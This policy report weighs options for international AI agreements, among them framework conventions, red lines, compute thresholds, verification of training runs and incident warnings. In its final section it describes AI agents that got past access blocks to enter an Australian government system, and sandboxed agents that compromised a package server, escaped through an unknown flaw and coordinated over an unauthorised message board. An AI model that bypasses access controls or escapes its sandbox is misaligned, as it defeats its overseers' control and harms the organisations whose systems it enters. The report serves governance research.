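
Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, turned the idea into a fairly complete plan for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The convention would have three aims: to share AI's benefits, to reduce global risks, and to make legitimate decisions about AI's future. They suggest nine possible protocols, including ones on access, concentrated power and manipulation. They would start with safety, because the harm could be enormous and might come soon. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

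- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need licences that met a global standard, including outside testing and protection against theft.
- Systems with tolerable but higher risk would be legal only in one international laboratory.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk from each kind of system. An agency would set standards and monitor states, a joint laboratory would do the restricted research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. When scientists disagreed about a system, the council would be guided by the more cautious estimates.

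The tiers allow the same treaty to work in different futures. If progress slowed and safety research succeeded, almost everything would fall into the lower two tiers. If capabilities grew faster than control methods, much frontier work would be confined to the laboratory or stopped. The breakout by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is some evidence for the second possibility, though a single incident can't settle the question.

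Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states adopt the protocol first. Without the United States and China, the group would mostly forbid its members to build systems that they could not afford anyway, but joining would require both countries to hand their most valuable research to an international laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to persuade states to accept such limits, or how to verify and enforce them.

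### Why ozone went faster than climate

The best evidence on framework conventions comes from two that started similarly. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set broad duties but no limits on any chemical. Thirty months later they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The convention and the protocol took effect within four months of each other. Every UN member has since joined both, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol controls.

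The 1992 climate convention was also broad. Its Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016, which Villalobos and Maas calculate was eleven and twenty-two years after the convention did. The gaps for the biodiversity convention were similar, at ten and twenty-one years. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

The ozone and climate conventions had different results because the problems were different, not because of vague language, which both contained. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna signing, so governments had alarming evidence and an existing treaty through which to act on it. The United States, a leading producer, wanted international limits. In 1992, by contrast,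 every economy depended on fossil fuels, which had no cheap substitute.

The Montreal Protocol also discouraged states from staying out by restricting members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to pay for them. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by qualified majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without a new ratification. This procedure would suit AI well, since a limit written for one generation of models soon goes out of date. But a government that fears being outvoted on rules for its most important industry would have a strong reason not to join.

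Training frontier models looks more like making CFCs than burning coal, because few companies do it and they need specialised equipment. This favours a protocol on frontier development. But there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model, and the country with most of the computing power opposes international control. The use of AI in offices and public services is much more like fossil fuel use, so protocols on jobs or dependence would probably be slow. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that governments should choose the subject of the first protocol more carefully than the wording of the convention.

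### Banning one thing at a time

A narrow ban would not cover most systemic societal risks from AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. According to the campaign's website, its backers include over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, 15 of whom have won the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement.

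The call does not name any lines, but the campaign's separate list of examples includes letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and building systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without permission.

Critics say that most proposed red lines are merely subjects for regulation. A red line, they argue, needs a recognisable point at which governments take drastic action. Models get better at copying themselves gradually, and no single test result marks when they become dangerous. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and some models may already help people who want to make weapons. Agreeing to a line so loose that the world may already have crossed it commits states to little. The critics add that supporters may have had very different bans in mind.

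The organisers reply that they deliberately left the wording open because a specific line would have lost them many signatures and negotiators should settle the exact words. A technical body could define each line and update the definition as the science changed. They also note that nuclear and aviation regulators use limits such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per year. The exact figure is a little arbitrary, but engineers still have to meet it.

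The reply makes a convincing case that a threshold must be chosen even where no natural one exists. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker, because engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe methods for estimating AI risk as still in their infancy. The critics are right that support for having red lines does not show support for any particular one. Even *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD website post that favours red lines, calls for bans on "specific" uses and behaviours.

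Some of the examples are vaguer than others. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is clear, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 that people should keep that decision. Bans on what people do with AI are generally easier to write than bans on what a model might be able to do, but most of the danger from loss of control falls under the second kind.

A clear ban can still be hard to check. Some supporters compared the treaty they wanted to those on nuclear tests and biological weapons, according to National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats*. Those treaties differ in how easily violations can be detected. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. The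 1972 biological weapons treaty banned work that a state could hide in an ordinary laboratory, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. A secret AI training run falls somewhere between the two, because a state would find it hard to hide a large data centre but could easily hide what it was used for.

*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, includes questions about what made earlier agreements fast or slow, which governments could champion an AI agreement, and what to do if the plan fails. The last question has become more urgent. A ban that Washington and Beijing already accept in principle, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, would be a modest place to start.

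### Doing without a central treaty

The Carnegie Endowment expected a regime complex to emerge and argues that this arrangement suits AI for three reasons. Governments have to work on several problems at once, from research to military use, and no single body is good at all of them. Different problems also require bodies with different members. Finally, separate groups can make progress without a treaty, which is important because ratification is slow and uncertain, particularly in the United States.

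Events have mostly followed this prediction. The Center on International Cooperation saw three kinds of activity in September 2026, each of which could proceed without the others: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's open processes.

But the number of agreements is a poor measure of success. The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment itself treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers left its rules badly fragmented. In the thirty-country case, a regime complex could produce a testing standard, a contact network and a fund, and still leave nobody responsible for the hospitals' shared supplier.

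Governments could reduce confusion over differing AI rules without creating a central authority. Costa Rica has suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that countries report their AI rules to a shared register, as members of the World Trade Organization report subsidies. Companies could then look up different countries' requirements in one place.

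The disagreement with Villalobos and Maas is smaller than it appears, because the climate regime complex itself includes a framework convention, along with funds, development banks, the G20 and networks of cities. An AI convention could likewise connect the work of existing bodies without replacing them. The remaining choice is whether to start with the convention or with smaller groups. Negotiating a convention now might keep rival systems from becoming entrenched, whereas a later one could copy what had worked in the smaller groups. Waiting looks more realistic because the United States is opposed, although it gives the rival systems more time to diverge.

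### Why a state might stay out of a deal that helps it

The same incentive problem arises under each of these legal forms. Suppose ten states are considering limits on AI development. Each state that restrains itself loses 3 but makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself.

A state that acts alone contributes 3 and receives 1, a net loss of 2. If all ten states act, each contributes 3 and receives 10, a net gain of 7. But each would do better by leaving the work to the other nine, because it would then receive 9 and contribute nothing.

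Now suppose that members also get something worth 2.5 that outsiders can't have. The last column of the table adds it.

| Other states that restrain themselves | Result of staying out | Result of joining | Result of joining with the members-only benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Three | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| All nine | 9 | 7 | 9.5 |

In every row, the extra benefit turns an advantage of 2 for staying out into an advantage of 0.5 for joining, so a state no longer has to trust the others before it signs. A small coalition can be worthwhile even without the extra benefit, because four members gain 1 each, although each would do better by leaving.

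Another solution is to make the treaty take effect only if all ten states ratify, and lapse if one leaves. Each state then chooses between 7 and nothing, so no special benefit is needed. But this gives every state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has still not entered into force.

The example leaves out who pays for the members-only benefit. If each member contributes 1 towards it, a state that joins alone again loses 0.5. The states in the example are also identical, whereas real states differ greatly. If restraint cost the leading AI country 10, it would need a private benefit of more than 9 to join alone. Its restraint would probably also be worth far more than 1 to everyone else, so the others might be willing to pay for it.

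The example also leaves out cheating. A real state could collect the benefit while keeping a secret training programme. Outsiders may gain more than safety when others hold back, because they can take their customers or build a military lead, so a state may give up more by holding back as more of its rivals slow down. Governments also disagree about the danger, and one that considers loss of control a fantasy would see almost no benefit in restraint.

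### What members could get

Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets and some of AI's benefits conditional on compliance. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exceptions, probably in part because a country that breaks them has something definite to lose.

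Market access is the inducement most likely to influence a country with large AI companies, and the certification plan for civilian AI relies on it. Members would need to keep their restrictions on access within world trade law, which allows some exceptions for safety and security.

*Shared testing* costs much less. A health ministry with no testers of its own could send a model to a common laboratory and get the results in its own language. This might easily be worth 2.5 to Kenya, but it is worth little to the United States, whose companies and government can run their own tests. Members could keep the testing service to themselves and still publish warnings of serious dangers, since an accident in a non-member country might affect them too.

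*Computing resources* are easy to ration, because whoever runs a data centre decides who may use it and can cut off a member that breaks the rules. Some countries are already pooling computing resources. Chatham House mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint AI research projects with Latin American and African partners. But countries outside the United States and China have too little computing power to offer one another much.

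*Emergency help* is the worst of the four to withhold. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks in a non-member country, refusing to help would harm patients and give the agent time to spread to members. A framework could reserve joint exercises and specialist training for members, but it should send warnings to everyone.

Three of these inducements work best on countries with no frontier developer, whose restraint matters least. In return for slowing down, the United States would most want proof that China had slowed down too, which only China can supply. China is in much the same position. Shared testing and a few data centres won't secure such a deal, though a convention could give it a legal basis and let other countries help check compliance.

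### Access and a vote

Many lower-income countries see access as part of a fair agreement rather than a reward for good behaviour. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that all states need a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models or "the deepest pockets". Secretary-General António Guterres said at the New Delhi summit that a "handful of countries" could not decide AI's future (South Asian Herald, 2026).

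Digital infrastructure is very unevenly distributed across regions. One speaker told a United Nations meeting that Africa attracted 3% of the world's data-centre investment in 2024, and that fast 5G mobile networks reached 12% of its people in 2025, compared with 70% in Asia and the Pacific. The speaker argued that rules would reproduce inequality if they assumed every country had computers, connections and specialist regulators. A small country might have to pay for audits of AI that it hardly uses.

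The strongest argument against a limit is that it would preserve the lead of countries that already have frontier models. If a treaty froze frontier development, American and Chinese companies could keep selling their existing models, while a Nigerian company could never build a rival. Nigeria would be helping to reduce a danger it did nothing to create. Poorer countries made a similar argument about climate change, after rich ones had burned coal for more than a century.

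These countries would give up almost nothing now by accepting a limit, since hardly any of them could train a frontier model, and they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. But the limit would still protect the lead of those who can train one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat sharing the gains as a moral and political imperative because the most severe risks fall on everyone. They also think that such promises are easier to make before the money arrives. As governments wait, the winners will have a better idea who they are and will be less willing to sign. One existing proposal for sharing the gains, the Windfall Clause, would have companies give away profits above a very high level, for example 1% of world output.

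The convention could promise access to computing time, training and models for ordinary public services without providing copies of the most dangerous models. It could keep tighter control over systems that could help someone make a pathogen. Penalties should not restrict access to models that hospitals rely on.

A vote is a separate demand, because a country can receive computing time and still have no say in the rules. Leaving countries out of negotiations can also make them unwilling to join a treaty later. India has declined to join the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime partly because it did not help to write it, as Villalobos and Maas note. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, the talks on the Council's AI treaty took about two years, but the absence of China, India, Russia and most of the global South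 could weaken the treaty's legitimacy.

One vote per country would let states without AI companies outvote those with them, which the United States would never accept. Weighting votes by computing power would give the United States most of the votes. Members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a workable compromise in 1990. Tightening limits on ozone-depleting substances by vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. An AI convention could similarly require majorities both of the states with frontier developers and of the states without them. Because only a few states have frontier developers, each of them would come close to having a veto, but the other states could also block decisions by voting together.

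### Breaking the rules and leaving

The legal form of an agreement is a poor guide to how well states will enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment compares two UN agencies, both based on treaties with almost universal membership. Members of the aviation agency can suspend a state's vote and are expected to ban airlines that break the rules. The shipping agency has almost no means of enforcement, and its audits became compulsory only in 2016. Even a court may not secure compliance. In 2016 a tribunal set up under the law of the sea treaty ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling.

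Villalobos and Maas explain that framework conventions normally create duties that each state must carry out whatever the others do. This is sensible for human rights, since one government's abuses don't excuse another's, but it would not work for a pause in frontier AI training, which developers and governments would accept only if their rivals paused too. A protocol on a pause would therefore have to specify what the other members may do if one resumes training, how quickly they may do it, and who decides that a breach has happened.

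A state that doesn't want to break a treaty can usually leave it. Canada gave notice in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and it left before the end of the first target period because it was going to miss its target. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United States joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and President Trump has taken the country out twice. An AI agreement that avoided the Senate would be quicker to join, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

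The climate convention requires a year's notice of withdrawal. That may be too short for an AI framework, because a state could prepare in secret, give notice, and spend the year assembling chips and researchers for a large training run. It would also keep any advanced chips or shared research it had received as a member.

An AI convention could make withdrawal less attractive by requiring an emergency meeting as soon as a state gives notice, continuing inspections for some years after it leaves, and obliging it to return or switch off equipment supplied under the agreement. Nuclear suppliers already attach lasting conditions to some of their exports. Stricter exit terms would discourage some governments from joining, so they are best attached to the protocols that supply chips or sensitive research, while the convention itself stays easier to leave. Trained models are harder to recover,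 because a state that returns its chips can still keep copies of the models it trained on them.

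## How would thresholds be set and compliance checked?

A protocol on frontier AI would need a threshold at which its duties begin, and a way for states to find out whether anyone has crossed it. Most proposals base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others base it on what the finished model can do, or on both.

### Counting operations

The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. The usual estimate is:

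training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

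6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 12 times the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities. (Some models use only part of themselves on each token, and for those the estimate counts only the active parameters.)

The EU's threshold still applied in April 2026, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, so anyone drafting an international text should check the current threshold before copying it.

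France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the Commission to review the figure regularly. They also wanted developers to notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, early enough for someone to object. They suggested a new threshold of 10²⁶, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The trillion-parameter model would narrowly exceed that too.

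### Why a fixed number ages

The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including many no longer near the frontier. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but there is also a reason to lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

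Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The real rate is uncertain and differs between tasks, but the reduction compounds quickly.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Compared with a threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 times the threshold |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Less than half |

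After three years the same ability needs one twenty-seventh of the computation, so a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold. To keep the rule equally strict, regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³. But if the threshold is meant to pick out the few leading developers rather than catch a particular dangerous ability, it has to rise as those developers use more computation.

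A training threshold also misses the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try many solutions and keep the best. The trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is tiny compared with the training run, but it can let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail. Regulators can't easily add this computation to the training total, because the amount depends on what each customer is willing to pay for. A better response is to test the model with as much computation as a rich user could buy.

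### Measuring what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids some of these problems because even a small, efficient model crosses it once it can do the dangerous task. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes how regulators might set one. They would choose varied tests of science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and use a statistical method to weight the scores. They would then combine the scores into a single number and compare it with that of a reference model they had chosen.

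A threshold based on general test scores would measure general ability rather than danger, and such tests lose their value once every leading model gets nearly full marks. Tests of specific dangers are harder to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade a government to act, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and designing practical tests from there.

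Developers also can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it, so most regulators would want a combined threshold. Models would have to be tested if their training used enough computation, and their duties would depend on the results. The EU's law already does a little of this. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as a systemic risk. Some EU researchers would add a model's reach, or how widely people use it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Including reach could cover the hospitals' shared supplier in the thirty-country case even if its models were no longer near the frontier, but it would also bring in many more companies.

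A combined rule that applied only to models crossing both thresholds would exempt dangerous models efficient enough to stay below one of them. Applying every duty to models that cross either threshold would burden large models that are harmless. A sensible compromise would require testing for models that cross either threshold and reserve the expensive duties for those with worrying results.

The limits on training computation vary widely between proposals for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four would make development illegal above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of the four would ban the trillion-parameter model outright, and the other two would allow it with a licence. Andrea Miotti, a campaigner for limits on advanced AI, helped to write both a proposed treaty in 2023 with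 a ban at 10²⁴ and a plan in 2025 with a ban at 10²⁷. This thousandfold increase suggests that the limits reflect judgements about what is practical as well as what is dangerous.

### A fixed cap and a conditional pause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a complete treaty in 14 articles. Governments would ban the development, possession and use of any civilian or military AI system above 10²⁴ operations. They would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much computation it took. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to follow rules on matters such as security, risk assessment and outside audits.

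Each government would report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, protect whistleblowers, and regularly practise stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. It would also report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. Members would review the cap at least once a year, and the text states that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. Members would also negotiate the creation of an agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust both thresholds, and research how to control powerful AI. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, and a member could leave with six months' notice.

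The ban on possession and use would be drastic now, because many models in daily use are above 10²⁴ and the draft makes no exception for them. A government that joined would have to switch off the models its hospitals relied on. The lower threshold would also cover small models. A model with one billion parameters and about 170 billion training tokens crosses 10²¹, and a single advanced chip could train it in roughly a month.

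Scholefield and colleagues designed their conditional treaty to avoid a fixed ban. A network of national AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and add other measures if compute proved a poor guide to risk. Developers could continue training models above the threshold, but public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine it at agreed points during training. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the company pause.

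| | Global compute cap (2023) | Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, regulation from 10²¹; human-level AI banned at any size | A compute threshold set by safety institutes, then an unacceptable risk found in testing |
| Main duties | Stop development and use above the cap; report large groups of chips; practise emergency shutdowns | Accept tests during training and audits of security and management; cloud companies identify customers and report their computing use |
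| Who decides | Member states at yearly reviews, and a future agency | Safety institutes judge the risk; governments enforce the pause |
| Way out of a pause | The agency may lift the cap on "compelling evidence" of safety | No procedure |

The first treaty would make the trillion-parameter model illegal from the start, while the second would let its developer begin work. Suppose that halfway through, testers find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems. The institute reports an unacceptable risk, and the government orders a pause. The company then adds safeguards and asks to resume.

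The conditional treaty doesn't specify what happens next, so negotiators would have to settle who repeats the tests, how long the institute has to answer, and whether rival companies with similar models must also stop. The cap has an exit, but there is no standard for "compelling evidence" and no voting rule for the agency. Both the yearly meeting and the agency could revise the cap, but there is no rule for which would prevail if they disagreed.

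The conditional treaty is also ambiguous about doubtful cases. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop a model whenever the evidence was unclear. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the same model continue. Because AI is so hard to test, the two standards could lead to different decisions in a large share of cases.

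They consider American and Chinese membership necessary. They also expect that institutes would need to accept one another's results, because a government may give deep access to its companies' models only to its own testers. China would then rely on an American institute's judgement of American models, and the United States would rely on a Chinese institute's judgement of Chinese models. They exclude risks to jobs, the environment and equality, which the proposals they reviewed do not directly cover.

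### Checking a declared training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors need to know that the training a state has declared follows the rules, and that the state has declared all of its training. In a declaration, for example, the developer of a trillion-parameter model might say that it will use 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 87 days.

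The *declaration* tells the authorities the size of the model, the amount of data and the place of training. At present they mostly have to rely on the company to report such figures accurately. Ansari points out that none of the EU, Britain or the United States had set up an independent technical way to check them. The 2023 American reporting rule ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

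*Registration* of the data centre lets inspectors check the company's declaration. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, then 40,000 chips working for 87 days do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the company's figure. If the register shows 80,000 chips at the site, the company has to explain how the other 40,000 were used.

*Records of chip use* help to answer that. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Electricity meters provide another check, since 40,000 chips of this kind draw about 40 megawatts. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which it was right 95% of the time when the computers' owners cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners trying to evade detection.

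More detailed records would show which model the chips trained. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could repeat a short stretch of training on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world as evidence for later checks. For agreements that also restrict research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automated reviews of code and logs of training data, though some of these methods need more work before inspectors could use them.

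The next step is *independent evaluation*, which depends on the earlier records because testers have to know that they are testing the model the company trained and will use. National institutes already test models together. The EU has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its powers may also cover models that a company uses only internally, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains. This matters because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

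*Protected reporting by employees* can reveal what is missing from the records, such as a second training run or an altered test result. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Employees need somewhere to report outside their own country because their government may be breaking the agreement. The 2023 treaty protects reports to a trusted international body as well as to the state.

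*Inspection* lets outsiders count the chips, read the meters, examine the records and interview staff. Inspections can be routine visits on a schedule or challenge inspections made when a violation is suspected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The international agency that some governments want could carry out both. But inspections require many staff and give only occasional views of a site that runs continuously.

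### Finding computing power that nobody declared

All these checks work only on known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten, one of whom helped write the conditional treaty, conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

New chips are fairly easy to follow, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to trace. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located data centres holding only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the remainder but might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

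Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. This limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

A site with 10,000 chips could train the trillion-parameter model in just under a year. After three years of threefold annual improvements in efficiency, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 13 days. Monitoring only the most visible sites is therefore enough to enforce a high threshold today, but not a low one, and it won't be enough for long if the threshold has to keep covering models of the same ability.

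### What works now and what needs research

Baker and colleagues assessed six layers of verification in 2025, using published research and 18 expert interviews. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026. The table combines these findings with those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Leave out privately owned machines |
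| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | Nobody knows how many violations they would reveal |
| Inspection of data centres | Usable now | Intrusive, and needs many inspectors |
| Register of advanced chips | Possible soon | Existing chips may be missing |
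| Software that checks a chip's location | Possible soon | Resistance to a determined state is unproven |
| Sensors and network monitors beside the chips | Needs research | Both sides have to trust the devices |
| Meters inside the chips, and proof of what they trained | Needs research | No working version fit for a treaty |

Methods that could confirm what a chip did without revealing a company's secrets would suit a treaty best, but they are also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would by then have dropped at least 400-fold.

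Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building can work with imperfect meters. Verification is therefore largely a political choice, since governments could have strong but intrusive checks fairly soon or wait years for discreet ones.

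Export controls would be a good way to practise checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established and video inspections as relatively established, and suggests that checks on where exported chips end up could later support international agreements. The United States already wants to know where its chips end up, so it could pay to develop methods that a treaty would need without first agreeing to one.

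### When testers disagree

Suppose a British institute reports that a model can attack a power grid, and an American institute reports that it can't. Both may have tested honestly, because small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably alter a model's performance, and one team may have given the model more time or better tools. A success that others can repeat should count for more than a failure, since the failure may only show that the testers didn't find the right approach.

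An agreement could require the two institutes to exchange methods and repeat the test together, with a third institute present and a deadline of perhaps two weeks. This would settle many disputes about what a model can do. A political body would still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the agreement would need to specify whether training stops in the meantime.

### Military sites

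Both treaty designs would cover military AI, at least in principle. If an agreement excluded it, states could never be sure that others weren't relabelling banned training runs as military ones. But a defence ministry is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors study its models, and an inspection could help an attacker.

Inspectors at military sites could limit themselves to counting chips and reading power meters, which would show how much computing took place but not what it was for. These measurements could help verify a cap on total computation, but not a rule about dangerous abilities. Methods that check a model without revealing it would help most here, but most of them still need research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably the hardest case.

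### Models that anyone can download

Inspecting data centres does little about open models, because users can change a model's behaviour on their own machines with far less computation than the original training took. Some proposals therefore limit further training as well. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would ban further training above 10²³ operations, but much less training than that can remove a model's safeguards.

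The most useful check on an open model comes before its release, when testers can examine it with and without its safeguards. If it is dangerous without them, the developer can still keep the files private. A treaty could require this test for models above a threshold. The test would do little about models already in circulation, and the 2023 treaty's ban on possessing models above its cap would be almost impossible to enforce against people with copies at home.

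### The cost to small states

Even a rich regulator has few testers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain its new powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Most countries could not assemble a team of that size, and those without large data centres would have little for one to inspect.

The cost of checking compliance depends largely on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would set the threshold lower still, monitoring any group of more than 16 H100 chips. A university in Nairobi with a few dozen chips for medical research would then have to satisfy the same kind of inspectorate as a frontier developer.

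A high threshold with a shared testing service would be much fairer. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes for countries that lack money or specialists. Ansari cites an estimate that a shared network of several dozen servers for checking where chips are could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A small state's duties could then be limited to registering any large data centre, requiring cloud companies to know their customers, and admitting inspectors on request.

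## How would countries warn each other about serious AI incidents?

When an AI agent breaks into computers in another country, the people at risk need to be warned within hours. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they don't provide that warning. In 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission at least twice, and no international rule specified which governments the company should warn or how quickly.

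### Two break-ins in 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, dates the earlier break-in to 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered nonpublic parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It read files and wrote others to an internal server, though Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the government. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed the case on 23 September, the day of the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI.

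The July break-in had warning signs. OpenAI was testing models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the wider internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in May, agents unexpectedly began using Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then found a separate, previously unknown flaw in it and used that to get out. The UN Scientific Panel's brief adds that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

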